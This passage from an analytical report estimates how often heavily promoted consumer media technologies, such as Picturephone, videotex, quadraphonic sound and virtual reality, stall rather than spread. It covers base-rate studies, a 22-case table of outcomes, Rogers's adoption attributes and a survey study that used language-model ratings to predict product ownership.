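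These averages are a poor basis for judging a struggling product by its age, for example by giving up on one that has not taken off after six years, because they come from products that did take off. Suppose companies launch 100 new kinds of product and half of the eventual successes take off within six years.

| | If 40 of the 100 eventually take off | If 10 of the 100 eventually take off |
|---|---|---|
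| Taken off by year six | 20 | 5 |
| Not yet taken off | 80 | 95 |
| Of those, will take off later | 20 | 5 |
| Chance for a product still waiting | 25% | 5% |

A researcher who studied only the successes would see the same timing in both columns, even though a product that has not yet taken off is five times as likely to do so in one column as in the other. The successes' sales histories can't show which column matches reality. Finding out requires counting the products that never took off, which statistical agencies and trade magazines had the least reason to record.

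Researchers who study the spread of products often make the problem worse by starting their data at take-off, as Golder and Tellis noted. This choice is reasonable because the smooth curves they fit don't describe the earlier years, but it limits their samples to products that took off, so the failure rate is always zero.

### Slowdowns and saddles

Growth after take-off nearly always stops for a while. In 2004 Golder and Tellis defined a slowdown as two consecutive years of sales below the previous peak, and found one in 96 percent of 23 American products. On average, it came when about 34 percent of households owned the product. In 2002 Jacob Goldenberg, Barak Libai and Eitan Muller looked for saddles, meaning a slump followed by a recovery, in 32 consumer electronics products in the United States. They found one in between a third and a half of the products, depending on how deep the slump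 had to be. These saddles typically lasted five years.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis, who describe both studies, ran the widest test of the idea, using sales data from 1950 to 2008. They counted each product in each country separately, so dishwashers in Germany were one case. Of the 156 cases that had taken off, 148 went into a slump, and sales in 120 of those (81 percent) had passed their old peak by the end of the data. By then, an average of 41 percent of households owned the product.

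The 81 percent recovery rate is twice what The Economist found for technologies in the trough. But the products in a saddle had already reached roughly three households in ten, while many technologies in the trough had barely reached anyone. The higher rate is good news for a popular product whose sales dip, but it doesn't apply to a headset or a new audio format that never became popular.

Slumps also ended in recovery less often for media products than for appliances. Six of the ten products were kitchen or laundry appliances, and the other four were DVD players, video recorders, video cameras and personal computers. Based on the paper's percentages and counts, about 52 of the slumps were in these four products, and 36 of those (roughly 69 percent) ended in recovery, compared with about 88 percent for appliances.

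Part of the gap comes from censoring. When the data ended, DVD players had slumped in ten countries and recovered in only one. The researchers' model allowed for some of the others to recover later, and estimated that 11 percent of the information and entertainment products would never recover. That estimate now looks too low, because streaming was about to replace discs and sales of DVD players probably never passed their old peak in most of the other nine countries. Those nine alone would be about 17 percent of the 52 slumps.

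The causes also differed. Appliance sales tended to slump during recessions, but recessions had no detectable effect on electronics. Slumps in electronics were more likely when ownership was near the level at which the same product had slumped in other countries. Chandrasekaran and Tellis take this as a sign of a gap between enthusiasts and ordinary buyers, who take little notice of what enthusiasts own. A burst of new patents also made a slump more likely, possibly because people waited for a better version, but patents made recovery more likely as well.

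Refrigerators are rarely replaced by a different kind of machine, but video recorders were replaced by DVD players, which were replaced by streaming. An old base rate for household durables will therefore overstate the chance of success for a device that another device could replace.

### Checking old forecasts

None of these samples is limited to technologies that had published forecasts of mass adoption. The closest evidence comes from researchers who checked old forecasts. In *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (1986), Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed markets that the business press of the 1960s and 1970s had expected to boom, and found that many never did. In his book *Megamistakes* (1989), Schnaars argued that forecasters had been dazzled by the technology and had paid too little attention to whether it offered ordinary customers enough benefit for the price.

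The forecasts had appeared in the press, and editors prefer bold ones, so they are not typical of what companies privately expected. That is an advantage for estimating how hyped technologies fare, since public promotion is part of the definition of hype. It is difficult to decide which forecasts count as successes, because a market that reaches half its forecast size five years late could be counted as a success or a failure.

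Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) used a cleaner sample, a list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and thought very likely by the end of the century. Because the list was complete and dated, nobody could leave out the failed forecasts unnoticed. Fewer than half of the forecasts proved good and timely. The share was about 80 percent in computers and communications, but below half in every other field.

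This suggests that a rate for technology in general could be too pessimistic for media. However, Albright judged whether innovations arrived, and arriving is easier than selling to millions of people. Quadraphonic records, 3D televisions and virtual reality headsets would all count as successes if arriving were enough. One pair of forecasters is also a small sample, and Kahn and Wiener may have known more about computers than about medicine.

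Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, suggests that one reason people keep expecting too much is that the most visible indicators of innovation keep rising. Patent applications and awards in the United States had grown about sixfold since 1984, and the number of scientific papers had doubled in ten years. Meanwhile, each dollar spent on research and development was producing less in many industries. Counts of patents and papers measure how hard people are working on a technology, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will want it.

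### Do 80 percent of new products fail?

The research reviewed in *New Product Failure Rates* (2013), by George Castellion and Stephen Markham, suggests that about 40 percent of new products fail. Castellion and Markham found no good evidence for the best-known figure, 80 percent. They attributed its persistence to repetition and to the self-interest of people who benefit from making failure look common, a group that would include consultants who sell help with product launches.

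Someone could still honestly get a failure rate near 80 percent by counting from an earlier stage. If a company considers 100 ideas, launches 20 and succeeds with 12, it has failed with 40 percent of its launches and 88 percent of its ideas. Anyone who hears only the percentage can't tell which rate it is.

Even the 40 percent is a failure rate for products, not technologies. Most new products are versions of something that already exists, such as another brand of shampoo or a new phone model, and their failure doesn't affect the category. Almost half of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied failed, for example, but the kinds of product they introduced generally survived. A technology can succeed even if most of the companies selling it go out of business. Companies can also survive the failure of a technology they sell, as CBS and RCA did when they gave up on quadraphonic sound and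 remained large record companies.

### Why the rates disagree

| Source | What went into the count | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Breakthrough technologies | Completing the whole hype cycle | About 20% succeeded |
| The Economist | Technologies that fell into the trough | Rising again | About 40% succeeded |
| Chandrasekaran and Tellis | Slumps in products that had taken off | Sales passing the old peak | 81% succeeded |
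| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 | Arriving roughly as forecast | Fewer than 50% succeeded |
| Castellion and Markham | New products, mostly in existing categories | Commercial success | About 60% succeeded |

Most of these results could be true of the same technologies. In a hypothetical set of 100, suppose 50 fall into the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 don't. Of the other 50, 30 spread steadily and 20 quietly fade away. Then 20 percent of all the technologies complete the cycle, and 60 percent of those that fall into the trough never recover, as in The Economist's estimates. Half of the 100 spread, but a marketing researcher who looked up sales histories would find only those 50 and would report that all of them took off.

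The measured failure rate depends as much on how long after launch technologies are counted as on which ones are included. On the averages above, a household product takes six years to take off, another nine to reach its first slump and eight more to recover, or 23 years in all. A count made after three years would include almost no successes, one made after 15 would find many products at their peak, and one made after 18 would find many in a slump. Speech recognition would have counted as a failure for many years after Gartner's first chart.

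Whether a technology has spread also depends on how much use is enough. Products typically took off when 1.7 percent of households owned them, which would be a little over 2 million American homes today. Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets worldwide by early 2023, so virtual reality has very probably passed that level. Yet it reached only 8 percent of IDC's forecast for 2020. Of these two measures, only the comparison with the forecast can identify a stall.

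If a forecaster knows only that large companies are promoting a technology, the best starting estimate is a roughly even chance that it will fall well short. Albright's result and the range implied by The Economist are both consistent with that estimate, though neither is precise enough to rule out a chance of one in three or two in three. The 60 percent failure rate applies only to technologies that have visibly lost favour, and the 81 percent recovery rate only to those that have reached about a third of homes.

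## What is the stall rate among media technologies?

That even chance comes from studies of technology in general, which mix media with kitchen appliances and medicine. The count below is limited to 22 media technologies that were sold in the United States and have known outcomes. It is an illustration, not a published dataset, and someone else would probably choose a slightly different list.

### Rules for the count

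A case qualifies if it is a consumer media technology that was launched in the United States, was backed by at least one large company and had a published forecast of mass adoption. The forecast condition is hard to apply evenly. Eight of the 22 cases have a forecast with a number and a date. For the other 14, the evidence that promoters expected a mass market is looser, such as a prediction that most films would come out in 3D, or the size of the launch.

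The 22 technologies, all launched at least ten years ago, are classified by their status ten years after launch. A technology has *spread* if at least a fifth of American households or people use it or, where only sales figures exist, if it has at least a fifth of its market. It has *reversed* if its makers have withdrawn it or its use has fallen by at least a quarter from an earlier peak. It is *niche* if it is below a fifth without such a fall. Niche and reversed technologies both count as stalled.

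Falling sales can make a successful technology look as if it has stalled. *Diagnosing the DVD Disappointment* (Coplan, 2006), a business school paper, reports that American shops sold 44 percent fewer DVD players on the day after Thanksgiving in 2005 than a year earlier. But a survey that December found a player in 82 percent of homes.

### Picturephone and videotex

In 1970 the telephone company AT&T introduced an improved Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a five-inch black-and-white screen. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 magazine issue about the service from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, the executive Julius Molnar predicted that Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century. A year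 after the service began in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. In 1973 AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide.

Before launch, Bell Labs tested the service with 41 sets in the offices of one company, Westinghouse, and reported that users were enthusiastic. But Westinghouse staff already had reasons to call one another, while a Pittsburgh subscriber in 1971 could reach at most 32 other sets in the city, most of them belonging to strangers. *Our love affair with the videophone* estimates that AT&T spent $500 million on research and development between 1966 and 1973. It also cites a 2004 paper by Steven Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, who blamed the service's failure on its high cost, the lack of other users and the absence of any real need.

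*Videotex* sent pages of news, shopping and banking to a television or terminal at home, usually by telephone line. *Videotex Market Forecast (1981-1990)* (Piskor, 1982), written for the Canadian government, collected forecasts of the number of American terminals in 1990. They ranged from 2.9 million to 45 million, with a median of 11.5 million. Piskor blamed the spread on disagreement about what counted as videotex. His own forecast for North America, which he considered conservative and middle-of-the-road, was 19.6 million. There were 71,000 terminals in 1981, so the number would have had to grow about 276-fold in nine years. Taking the middle of many forecasts did little to prevent error, because almost all of them assumed that households wanted the service.

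The newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched its videotex service, Viewtron, in October 1983. The early terminals cost $900 and worked only with Viewtron, according to Boulder Community Network's *Videotex*. Knight-Ridder spent $50 million before closing the service in 1986. By then it had redesigned Viewtron for personal computers, so users no longer needed the special terminal. Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986) reported that Viewtron grew from about 3,000 subscribers to more than 20,000 in its last six months. The market was still small. Americans had some 12 million home computers, but only about a million owners had the modem needed to connect one to a telephone line, according to Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*. The American Journalism Review estimated that companies lost at least $100 million on videotex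 in total.

Both ideas eventually succeeded in another form. People now make video calls on phones and computers they already own, and read the news and do their banking on the web.

### Videodiscs and MiniDisc

RCA's videodisc was a grooved disc that a player read with a diamond stylus, like a record. RCA launched it in February 1981 with a satellite broadcast to 14,000 dealer staff in 75 cities, according to Television Digest's *Videodisc -- Boom or Bust?* (1982). It expected to sell 200,000 players that year and sold about half as many. One reason for its confidence was market research that had found more than 4 million households interested in buying a player early on, according to an RCA press release reproduced by the fan site CED Magic. RCA and its partners sold about 750,000 players before RCA abandoned the format in 1984, as Audioholics' *The Biggest Failures in Consumer Audio/Video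 Electronics History* (2018) reports. *Slipped Disc* (Koepp, 1984) puts the loss at $580 million. A player cost about as much as a video recorder but couldn't record, and the discs cost up to $35 each.

LaserDisc, which used a laser instead of a stylus, had a better picture and lasted much longer. Audioholics dates it from 1978, while Television Digest puts the first regional sales at the end of 1980. LaserDisc also couldn't record, and the players and discs were expensive, so it remained a format for enthusiasts until the DVD replaced it.

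In 1992 Sony launched MiniDisc, a small recordable digital disc meant to succeed the cassette. The same year, Philips and Panasonic brought out a rival, the Digital Compact Cassette, whose machines also played old cassettes. Neither caught on in America. MiniDisc had modest success in Japan and lingered until the early 2010s.

### Satellite radio, e-readers and smart speakers

Satellite radio sends dozens of channels to cars and homes for a monthly fee. XM began service in 2001 and Sirius in 2002, and the companies merged in 2008. By the end of 2011 they had about 22 million subscriptions, or fewer than one for every five households. Coplan cites a December 2005 survey that found satellite radio in 24 percent of homes. The two companies then had only about 9 million subscriptions, roughly one for every 12 households, so the survey probably overstated ownership about threefold. A researcher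 who relied on it would have counted satellite radio as a success after four years.

E-readers became popular after Amazon released the Kindle in 2007. About a third of American adults owned one in early 2014, but only about a fifth did a year later. Many people were reading e-books on phones and tablets instead, so the fall in e-reader ownership did not mean that people had given up e-books.

Smart speakers answer spoken requests. Amazon released the first popular one, the Echo, in late 2014, and Google and Apple followed. About a third of Americans had one ten years later, so they count as having spread, although growth had levelled off by then. People use them mostly for music, timers and the weather, so the number of owners is more impressive than how much they use them.

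### Colour television and podcasts

On a list drawn up in the 1950s, colour television would have looked like one of the worst failures. RCA put its first sets on sale in 1954, and its chairman, David Sarnoff, predicted up to 1.5 million in use by mid-1956. Time's *Faded Rainbow* (1956) reported that at most 75,000 were in use that autumn, 5 percent of the forecast, and called colour the year's "most resounding industrial flop". The president of General Electric complained that a colour set practically required an engineer living in the house.

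Production of colour television sets then hardly grew for years. Manufacturers made 90,000 sets in both 1956 and 1959, 450,000 in 1962 and 1.5 million in 1964, according to Reitan's *Early Color Television Receiver Production*. *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1992) found that 106 of 158 stations in the 40 largest cities could already transmit network colour by 1957. But there was little colour programming, and in the 1960s a colour set still cost three to five times as much as a black-and-white one.

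Ten years after its launch, colour television was still a niche product. Television Obscurities' *The Color Revolution* cites counts by the network NBC of 1.62 million colour homes in January 1964 and 2.86 million a year later, or about 3 and 5 percent of homes with television. Adoption then sped up, and Time's *The Spread of Color*, published ahead of 1967, reported that the ratings company Nielsen had found colour sets in 16 percent of television homes, up from 9 percent a year earlier. By 1974, two-thirds of households had a colour set, according to The Henry Ford's *Color TV is Here*.

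Forecasts improved once colour had taken off. In the article reproduced in Early Television Foundation's *NBC Hatches Rainbow of Color*, NBC predicted that 82 percent of homes would have colour by 1977. According to the Boston Fed, 83 percent had it in 1980, so NBC was only a little early. Sarnoff had made his forecasts before ordinary buyers had shown any interest.

Even a close precedent can be a poor guide if it is the only one. Reitan thought colour television's slow start might be a bad omen for high-definition television (HDTV), because sharper pictures seemed a smaller improvement than colour. Farrell and Shapiro correctly doubted that many Americans would see HDTV at home before 2000, though they expected it to win eventually. In fact HDTV took about one decade to pass half of households, while colour took about two. *Switch to HDTV went quicker than to color TV* dates those milestones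 to 2009 for HDTV and 1973 for colour.

Podcasts, the other slow success, became widely available in 2005, when Apple added them to iTunes. About 17 percent of Americans listened each month in 2015, just under the threshold, and more than half did in 2025.

### The 22 cases

Six rows rest on rounded, widely reported figures rather than on a single publication, and they are less secure than the others.

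| Technology | Launch | Forecast | Ten years after launch | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour television | 1954 | 1.5 million sets in use by mid-1956 | 3 to 5% of TV homes | Niche | Time; Television Obscurities |
| Stereo records | 1958 | No dated figure | Labels were dropping mono albums | Spread | Widely reported |
| Quadraphonic sound | 1970 | 70% of the audio business by end of 1973 | Abandoned | Reversed | Billboard |
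| Picturephone | 1970 | 1 million subscribers by 1980 | Abandoned | Reversed | Invention & Technology |
| Video recorders | 1975 | At least 25% of homes by 1990 | 20.9% of TV homes | Spread | U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003) |
| LaserDisc | 1978 | No dated figure | Modest sales to enthusiasts | Niche | Audioholics |
| RCA videodisc | 1981 | 200,000 players in 1981 | Abandoned in 1984 | Reversed | Television Digest; Audioholics |
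| Compact disc | 1983 | No dated figure | Over 70% of TV homes after 14 years | Spread | Coplan |
| Home videotex | 1983 | 11.5 million terminals by 1990 (median) | Main services closed by 1986 | Reversed | Piskor; American Journalism Review |
| MiniDisc | 1992 | No dated figure | Few American buyers | Niche | Audioholics |
| DVD | 1997 | No dated figure | 82% of homes after eight years | Spread | Coplan |
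| HDTV | 1998 | Would win once costs fell | About half of households | Spread | Farrell and Shapiro; *Switch to HDTV went quicker than to color TV* |
| SACD and DVD-Audio | 1999 | No dated figure | Few titles, few buyers | Niche | Audioholics |
| Satellite radio | 2001 | No dated figure | Under a fifth of households | Niche | Widely reported |
| Digital 3D cinema | 2005 | Most or all films | 12 to 16% of box office, down from 21% | Reversed | Thompson; Display Daily |
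| Podcasts | 2005 | No dated figure | 17% listened monthly | Niche | Widely reported |
| E-readers | 2007 | No dated figure | About a fifth of adults, down from a third | Reversed | Widely reported |
| 3D television | 2010 | No dated figure | No longer made | Reversed | Thompson |
| Music streaming | 2011 | No dated figure | Over 80% of recorded music revenue | Spread | Widely reported |
| Google Glass | 2013 | Nearly 10 million smart glasses by 2016 | Withdrawn | Reversed | IHS |
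| Smart speakers | 2014 | No dated figure | About a third of people | Spread | Widely reported |
| Consumer virtual reality | 2016 | 76 million headsets shipped in 2020 | Shipments falling since 2021 | Reversed | IDC |

### From the table to a rate

Fifteen of the 22 cases stalled and seven spread. The simplest estimate of the stall rate is 15/22, or 68 percent, but small samples can give extreme answers that way. Two stalls in two cases would give 100 percent, which nobody should believe. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary stall and one imaginary success:

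estimated rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Adding one to the number of stalls and two to the number of cases gives an estimated stall rate of 75 percent for two stalls in two cases, and 67 percent (16/24) for 15 stalls in 22 cases. If every possible rate was equally likely before the 22 cases were counted, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between 50 and 81 percent.

That interval is too narrow because it assumes the cases are independent, but RCA alone backed colour television, a quadraphonic format and the videodisc. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for doubts about the verdicts or the choice of cases.

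Reclassifying one technology changes the estimated stall rate by about 4 points, and some classifications are close. Video recorders passed the one-fifth threshold by less than a percentage point in 1985, and would count as stalled if the threshold were a quarter. By 1990, about 63 million homes had one, according to Nielsen figures in the Los Angeles Times' *VCR (Very Cool Revolt)*, or roughly two-thirds of homes with television. The trade press had predicted a minimum of 25 percent. Lowering the threshold to 15 percent would make satellite radio and podcasts successes and cut the stall rate to 58 percent.

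The stall rate also depends on the launch dates chosen. The table dates music streaming from 2011, when Spotify reached the United States, but the big record companies had launched their own subscription services in late 2001, with little success. If streaming were dated from then, it would count as another stall at ten years.

### What happens under other choices

| Choice | Stalls | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
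|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, ten years after launch | 15 of 22 | 67% | 50–81% |
| Cases launched by 2006, after ten years | 11 of 16 | 67% | 48–83% |
| The same 16, after twenty years | 9 of 16 | 56% | 36–74% |
| Only cases with a dated, numerical forecast | 7 of 8 | 80% | 57–96% |
| Related failures merged | 12 of 19 | 62% | 44–78% |
| Broad ideas, judged in 2026 | 6 of 17 | 37% | 20–55% |

Judging the technologies after twenty years instead of ten lowers the stall rate from 67 to 56 percent, because colour television and podcasts no longer count as stalled. Only 16 of the technologies are at least twenty years old. Ten years is a harsh test for some products. According to Coplan, mobile phones took 18 years to reach 70 percent of American television homes, and personal computers took nearly 25. But waiting longer can also turn a success into a reversal. By 2017, twenty years after the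 DVD's launch, streaming had destroyed much of the market for discs. Counting the DVD as reversed would put the twenty-year rate at 61 percent.

A stricter rule that counts only technologies with a dated numerical forecast leaves eight cases, of which only the video recorder spread. This rule probably makes the sample worse. Writers still quote Sarnoff's and AT&T's forecasts because they were so wrong, while few people had any reason to repeat a sound forecast for the DVD. The 80 percent figure therefore partly reflects which forecasts people like to quote.

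Some of these failures are related and could be counted together: RCA's videodisc with LaserDisc, 3D cinema with 3D television, and quadraphonic sound with the later surround discs. Merging these three pairs lowers the stall rate to 62 percent.

A more drastic version groups products by the idea behind them and counts an idea as a success if it has spread by now. The videodisc then counts as a success because of the DVD, Picturephone because of video calls, and videotex because of the web. Smart glasses become undecided, which leaves 17 cases. The failures are surround music, MiniDisc, satellite radio, e-readers, 3D and virtual reality. The estimate falls to 37 percent.

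The stall rates of 67 and 37 percent differ mostly because they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in a videotex company in 1983 needed the 67 percent rate, because the web arrived too late to help Knight-Ridder's videotex business. The 37 percent rate was the right one for asking whether people would ever read the news on a screen at home, but it understates how often technologies stall, because a broad enough description will match something that succeeded.

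### Which failures people remember

The list of cases is probably a bigger source of error than any of these choices. It includes well-known flops because people remember them, and it leaves out successes so ordinary that people forget they were once uncertain. Television, MP3 players, digital video recorders, smartphones, tablets and streaming video all had large backers and passed the one-fifth threshold within ten years. Adding these six gives 15 stalls in 28 cases, or 54 percent.

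People also forget failures. Audioholics lists several that are missing from the table, including Elcaset, a larger and better-sounding cassette from 1977, and Digital Audio Tape, which stayed mostly in studios because the music industry feared piracy. The list also includes the Digital Compact Cassette and DIVX, a disc that customers rented for two days and threw away. Adding these four to the original 22 gives 19 stalls in 26 cases, an estimated rate of 71 percent. Adding both groups gives 19 stalls in 32 cases, an estimated rate of 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 72 percent.

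Lists of flops also sometimes include products that sold well. Audioholics includes the 8-track tape but notes that it was "incredibly popular" until the cassette replaced it. Clumsy products make better stories, even if they sold well, than decent products that sold badly. Verdicts can also be written too early. Invention & Technology concluded that most people didn't want to see the person they were talking to, which was reasonable at the time but looks wrong now.

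A better sample would follow every product in old trade-show catalogues or launch announcements, which were written before anyone knew the results. The sample used by Vartanova and colleagues comes closer to this than a list drawn from memory. Their 65 products, introduced over about two decades, included obscure ones, and they ran follow-up surveys partly to get more ratings of these. But they were studying ownership in general, so they didn't require that a product had been heavily promoted or forecast to reach mass adoption.

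Until someone does this for hyped media technologies, a reasonable estimate is that a particular format or device has about a 60 percent chance of stalling within ten years. The broader idea behind it probably has closer to a 40 percent chance of stalling over several decades.

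## Which features set stalled technologies apart from those that spread?

The stall rate of about 60 percent is an average across all new formats and devices. A forecaster could adjust it for a new technology if the ones that stalled shared features that the successes lacked. Researchers have looked for such features for decades, mostly with a list that the sociologist Everett Rogers drew up.

### Rogers's five attributes

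Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, describes a new product or practice by five attributes:

- *Relative advantage*: how much better it seems than what it replaces, whether in money, convenience or status.
- *Compatibility*: how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs.
- *Complexity*: how hard it seems to understand and use.
- *Trialability*: how easily people can try it on a limited basis.
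- *Observability*: how visible its results are to others.

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four features speed it up. Rogers argued that adoption depends on how potential buyers see the product, even if experts see it differently.

Quadraphonic sound seems to do badly on nearly every criterion. For example, it was only a small improvement over stereo, and it was difficult to try at home. But it is easy to judge a technology this way when its outcome is already known.

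Rogers reported that the five attributes explained 49 to 87 percent of the variation in how fast innovations spread. He admitted that most of the research behind this was "postdiction instead of prediction", because researchers asked people about an innovation after they had decided whether to adopt it. Someone who has used a device for a year will probably call it easy to use, so perceived ease can result from adoption as well as cause it.

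One of Rogers's own examples shows how quickly a judgement can go out of date. He contrasted pocket calculators, which had spread rapidly, with home video recorders, which had reached only about 3 percent use in eight years. By 1990 most American homes had a video recorder. Rogers knew that an innovation's attributes change. A calculator that cost about $250 in 1972 cost about $10 a few years later, and he wondered whether it was still the same innovation.

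The classic evidence that observability helps a technology spread is a study of hybrid seed corn in two Iowa communities, retold by Legal Evolution, a website about innovation in the legal profession. Farmers adopted the seed about six years after first hearing of it, on average, and seeing better corn on a neighbour's land persuaded most of them. A colour television in a neighbour's living room probably had a similar effect, but a virtual reality headset shows its picture only to the wearer.

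### Forty years of follow-up studies

Tornatzky and Klein (1982) pooled 75 articles in *Innovation Characteristics and Innovation Adoption-Implementation* and found that relative advantage, compatibility and complexity had the most consistent links with adoption. Two later reviews returned to the question. Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014) covered 226 publications in *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes*, and Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014) combined 58 studies of information technology in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems*.

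| Attribute | Tornatzky and Klein: link with adoption | Kapoor and colleagues: average result | Weigel and colleagues: correlation with adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Among the most consistent | Significant | 0.42 |
| Compatibility | Among the most consistent | Significant | 0.43 |
| Complexity | Among the most consistent | Significant | −0.28 |
| Trialability | Less support | Not significant | 0.32 |
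| Observability | Less support | Not significant | 0.38 |

The last two columns differ on trialability and observability. Kapoor and colleagues' result is weak evidence that these attributes don't matter, because they averaged the studies' significance levels, a rough method, and only about one in 20 studies of trialability and one in 28 of observability gave them usable statistics. Weigel and colleagues found that the link with complexity varied too much between studies to generalise.

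Relative advantage accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the outcomes these studies predicted (the square of its 0.42 correlation). Some of those outcomes were people's intention to adopt, rather than what they later did.

Most of this work can't explain why some technologies stall, because more than 85 percent of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed covered only one innovation, comparing people rather than products. Such a study might show that people who find online banking easy are more likely to use it, but not why online banking spread and banking by videotex didn't. Tornatzky and Klein had recommended that researchers compare several innovations and measure opinions before people decide whether to adopt. Thirty years later, 78 percent of the studies of relative advantage still measured opinions after the decision.

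It is much easier to propose further attributes than to test them. Tornatzky and Klein identified 25 attributes besides Rogers's five, including flexibility, reliability and scientific status. *Innovation Adoption Attributes* (2014) reviewed 129 later publications and found that 17 of the 25 did not appear in any of them as attributes of an innovation. Ease of use did appear, and it usually went with adoption. The main exceptions were in studies of online government services, perhaps because people using them already found the internet easy.

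### A test on 65 products

Vartanova and colleagues came closer to the design that Tornatzky and Klein wanted, because they compared many products. In spring 2022 they surveyed 678 American adults through the online panel Prolific. Each person saw a list of either 25 products with AI features or 40 without, and ticked those they had heard of and those their household owned. They then rated some of the products they knew on a 1-to-7 scale. The questions asked what people in general think of a product, so that non-owners could answer too.

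The main forecast used the product's age and four ratings, which were usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social influence, meaning whether people use a product because others want them to. It left out price because nobody knows the price of a product that hasn't launched, and the availability of help and compatible products because these build up after a product becomes popular.

They then removed one product, fitted a formula to the other 64, and used it to predict how many people owned the missing one. They repeated this for each of the 65 products, using ownership in 2022 and again in January 2025, when they surveyed 683 people. They also had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate the products without web access.

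| What the forecast used | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| The product's age | 14.4 |
| Age and people's ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Four extra numbers can make a formula fit better by chance, so the researchers gave each product another product's ratings, chosen at random, and repeated the test 100 times with the Claude ratings. The average error was 14.8 points, and no random pairing came close to 7.1.

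Ease of use predicted ownership most strongly, whether people or Claude rated the products. With people's ratings, a product one standard deviation easier to use than an otherwise equal one had about 1.56 times the odds of being owned. If 20 percent of people owned the harder product, about 28 percent would own the easier one. With Claude's ratings, about 34 percent would own the easier one.

These weights don't prove that ease makes people buy. Products rated as easy to use also tended to score well on social influence, value for money and available help, and the four ratings were so closely correlated (0.72 to 0.97) that they were almost a single score. A rating of "easy to use" may therefore partly mean that a product is familiar, affordable and ordinary. Vartanova and colleagues, who had 65 products to work with, advise against treating the weights as separate effects.

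The ratings didn't help predict changes in ownership. A forecast that ownership in 2025 would be the same as in 2022 was off by 3.2 points on average. A forecast based on 2022 ownership and the product's age was off by 2.6 points, and adding the ratings didn't reduce the error further. Ownership of most products barely changed over those three years, so there was little change to predict.

Ownership of a few media products did change. Smart speakers fell from 39.3 to 33.9 percent, while virtual reality headsets rose from 11.2 to 16.8 percent even though headset shipments were falling. Smart glasses rose from 2.6 to 3.5 percent. The panel doesn't represent all Americans, so these levels are only a rough guide.

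### Did the language models already know the answers?

The models rated the products in 2026, when it was public knowledge which ones had become common. They couldn't have looked up the survey's unpublished ownership figures, but public information about the failure of hoverboards, for example, might have led them to rate hoverboards as less useful.

Vartanova and colleagues checked whether knowledge of outcomes influenced the ratings by comparing an older and a newer release of each model. Both releases rated the 65 original products and 16 launched in 2024 and early 2025, whose outcomes could appear only in the newer release's training data. If that knowledge mattered, the newer release should have rated the successes among those 16 higher, and the failures lower, than the older release did.

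That didn't happen. Ratings of the 65 old products also changed between releases, by about 0.26 points for Claude and 0.15 for GPT, although both releases had information on how those products had fared. The newer releases evidently used the scale differently. For the 16 new products, the more a Claude model's information about a product had changed, the less its rating of that product changed. GPT's ratings showed no such relationship. For the few products whose success or failure had become clear between releases, ratings moved in the same direction whether the product had succeeded or failed.

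The check can't rule out that hindsight shaped the main result, because every release's training data already covered how the 65 products had done. The social influence ratings are a particular concern because the models' ratings had almost no correlation with people's (0.03 for Claude and 0.11 for GPT). The researchers think the models rated how widely people use a product instead, which is very close to what the ratings were supposed to predict. For ease of use, the correlations with people's ratings were above 0.8.

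The models also led on the 26 best-known products, where the error was 9.9 points with Claude's ratings and 13.3 with people's, so their lead isn't just a result of having too few human raters for obscure products. Even so, the improvement from 14.4 to 12.0 is the safer guide to the value of such ratings, and it may still overstate that value because the people surveyed also knew which products had caught on.

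The researchers made some forecasts whose outcomes nobody could have known, predicting what share of people in 2027 would own each of 11 products from 2025 and 2026. The forecasts for an always-listening AI wristband were 0.6 percent with Claude's ratings and 1.4 percent with GPT's, and no product's forecast was above 8 percent. If most of the products stay obscure, as new products often do, the forecasts will look accurate without showing that the method can pick out a hit.

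### Scoring the media technologies

The 22 media technologies behind the stall rate give a more direct comparison, though a much cruder one. Accounts of why they failed keep returning to the same obstacles, which can be scored as present or absent:

- *New device*: users had to buy or rent equipment made for it.
- *Surcharge*: an album, film or month of service cost more than the usual alternative.
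- *Rival formats*: incompatible versions competed for years.
- *Thin content*: in its early years there was little to play or do on it, or few people to reach.
- *Discomfort*: it made many users feel ill or gave them sore eyes.
- *Awkwardness*: using it in company was awkward or made others uneasy.
- *Small gain*: it did little for most people that they couldn't already do well enough.
- *No cheap trial*: people couldn't try it for a few dollars or on equipment they already had.

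The scores are judgements, and a few were close calls. The DVD, for example, has no mark for rival formats because the rental disc DIVX lasted only about a year.

| Technology | New device | Surcharge | Rival formats | Thin content | Discomfort | Awkwardness | Small gain | No cheap trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | | | | | | | | | |
| Stereo records | x | x | | | | | | x | 3 |
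| Video recorders | x | | x | | | | | x | 3 |
| Compact disc | x | x | | | | | | x | 3 |
| DVD | x | | | | | | | x | 2 |
| HDTV | x | | | x | | | x | x | 4 |
| Music streaming | | | | | | | | | 0 |
| Smart speakers | x | | x | | | x | x | | 4 |
| **Stalled** | | | | | | | | | |
| Colour television | x | | | x | | | | x | 3 |
| Quadraphonic sound | x | x | x | x | | | x | x | 6 |
| Picturephone | x | x | | x | | x | x | x | 6 |
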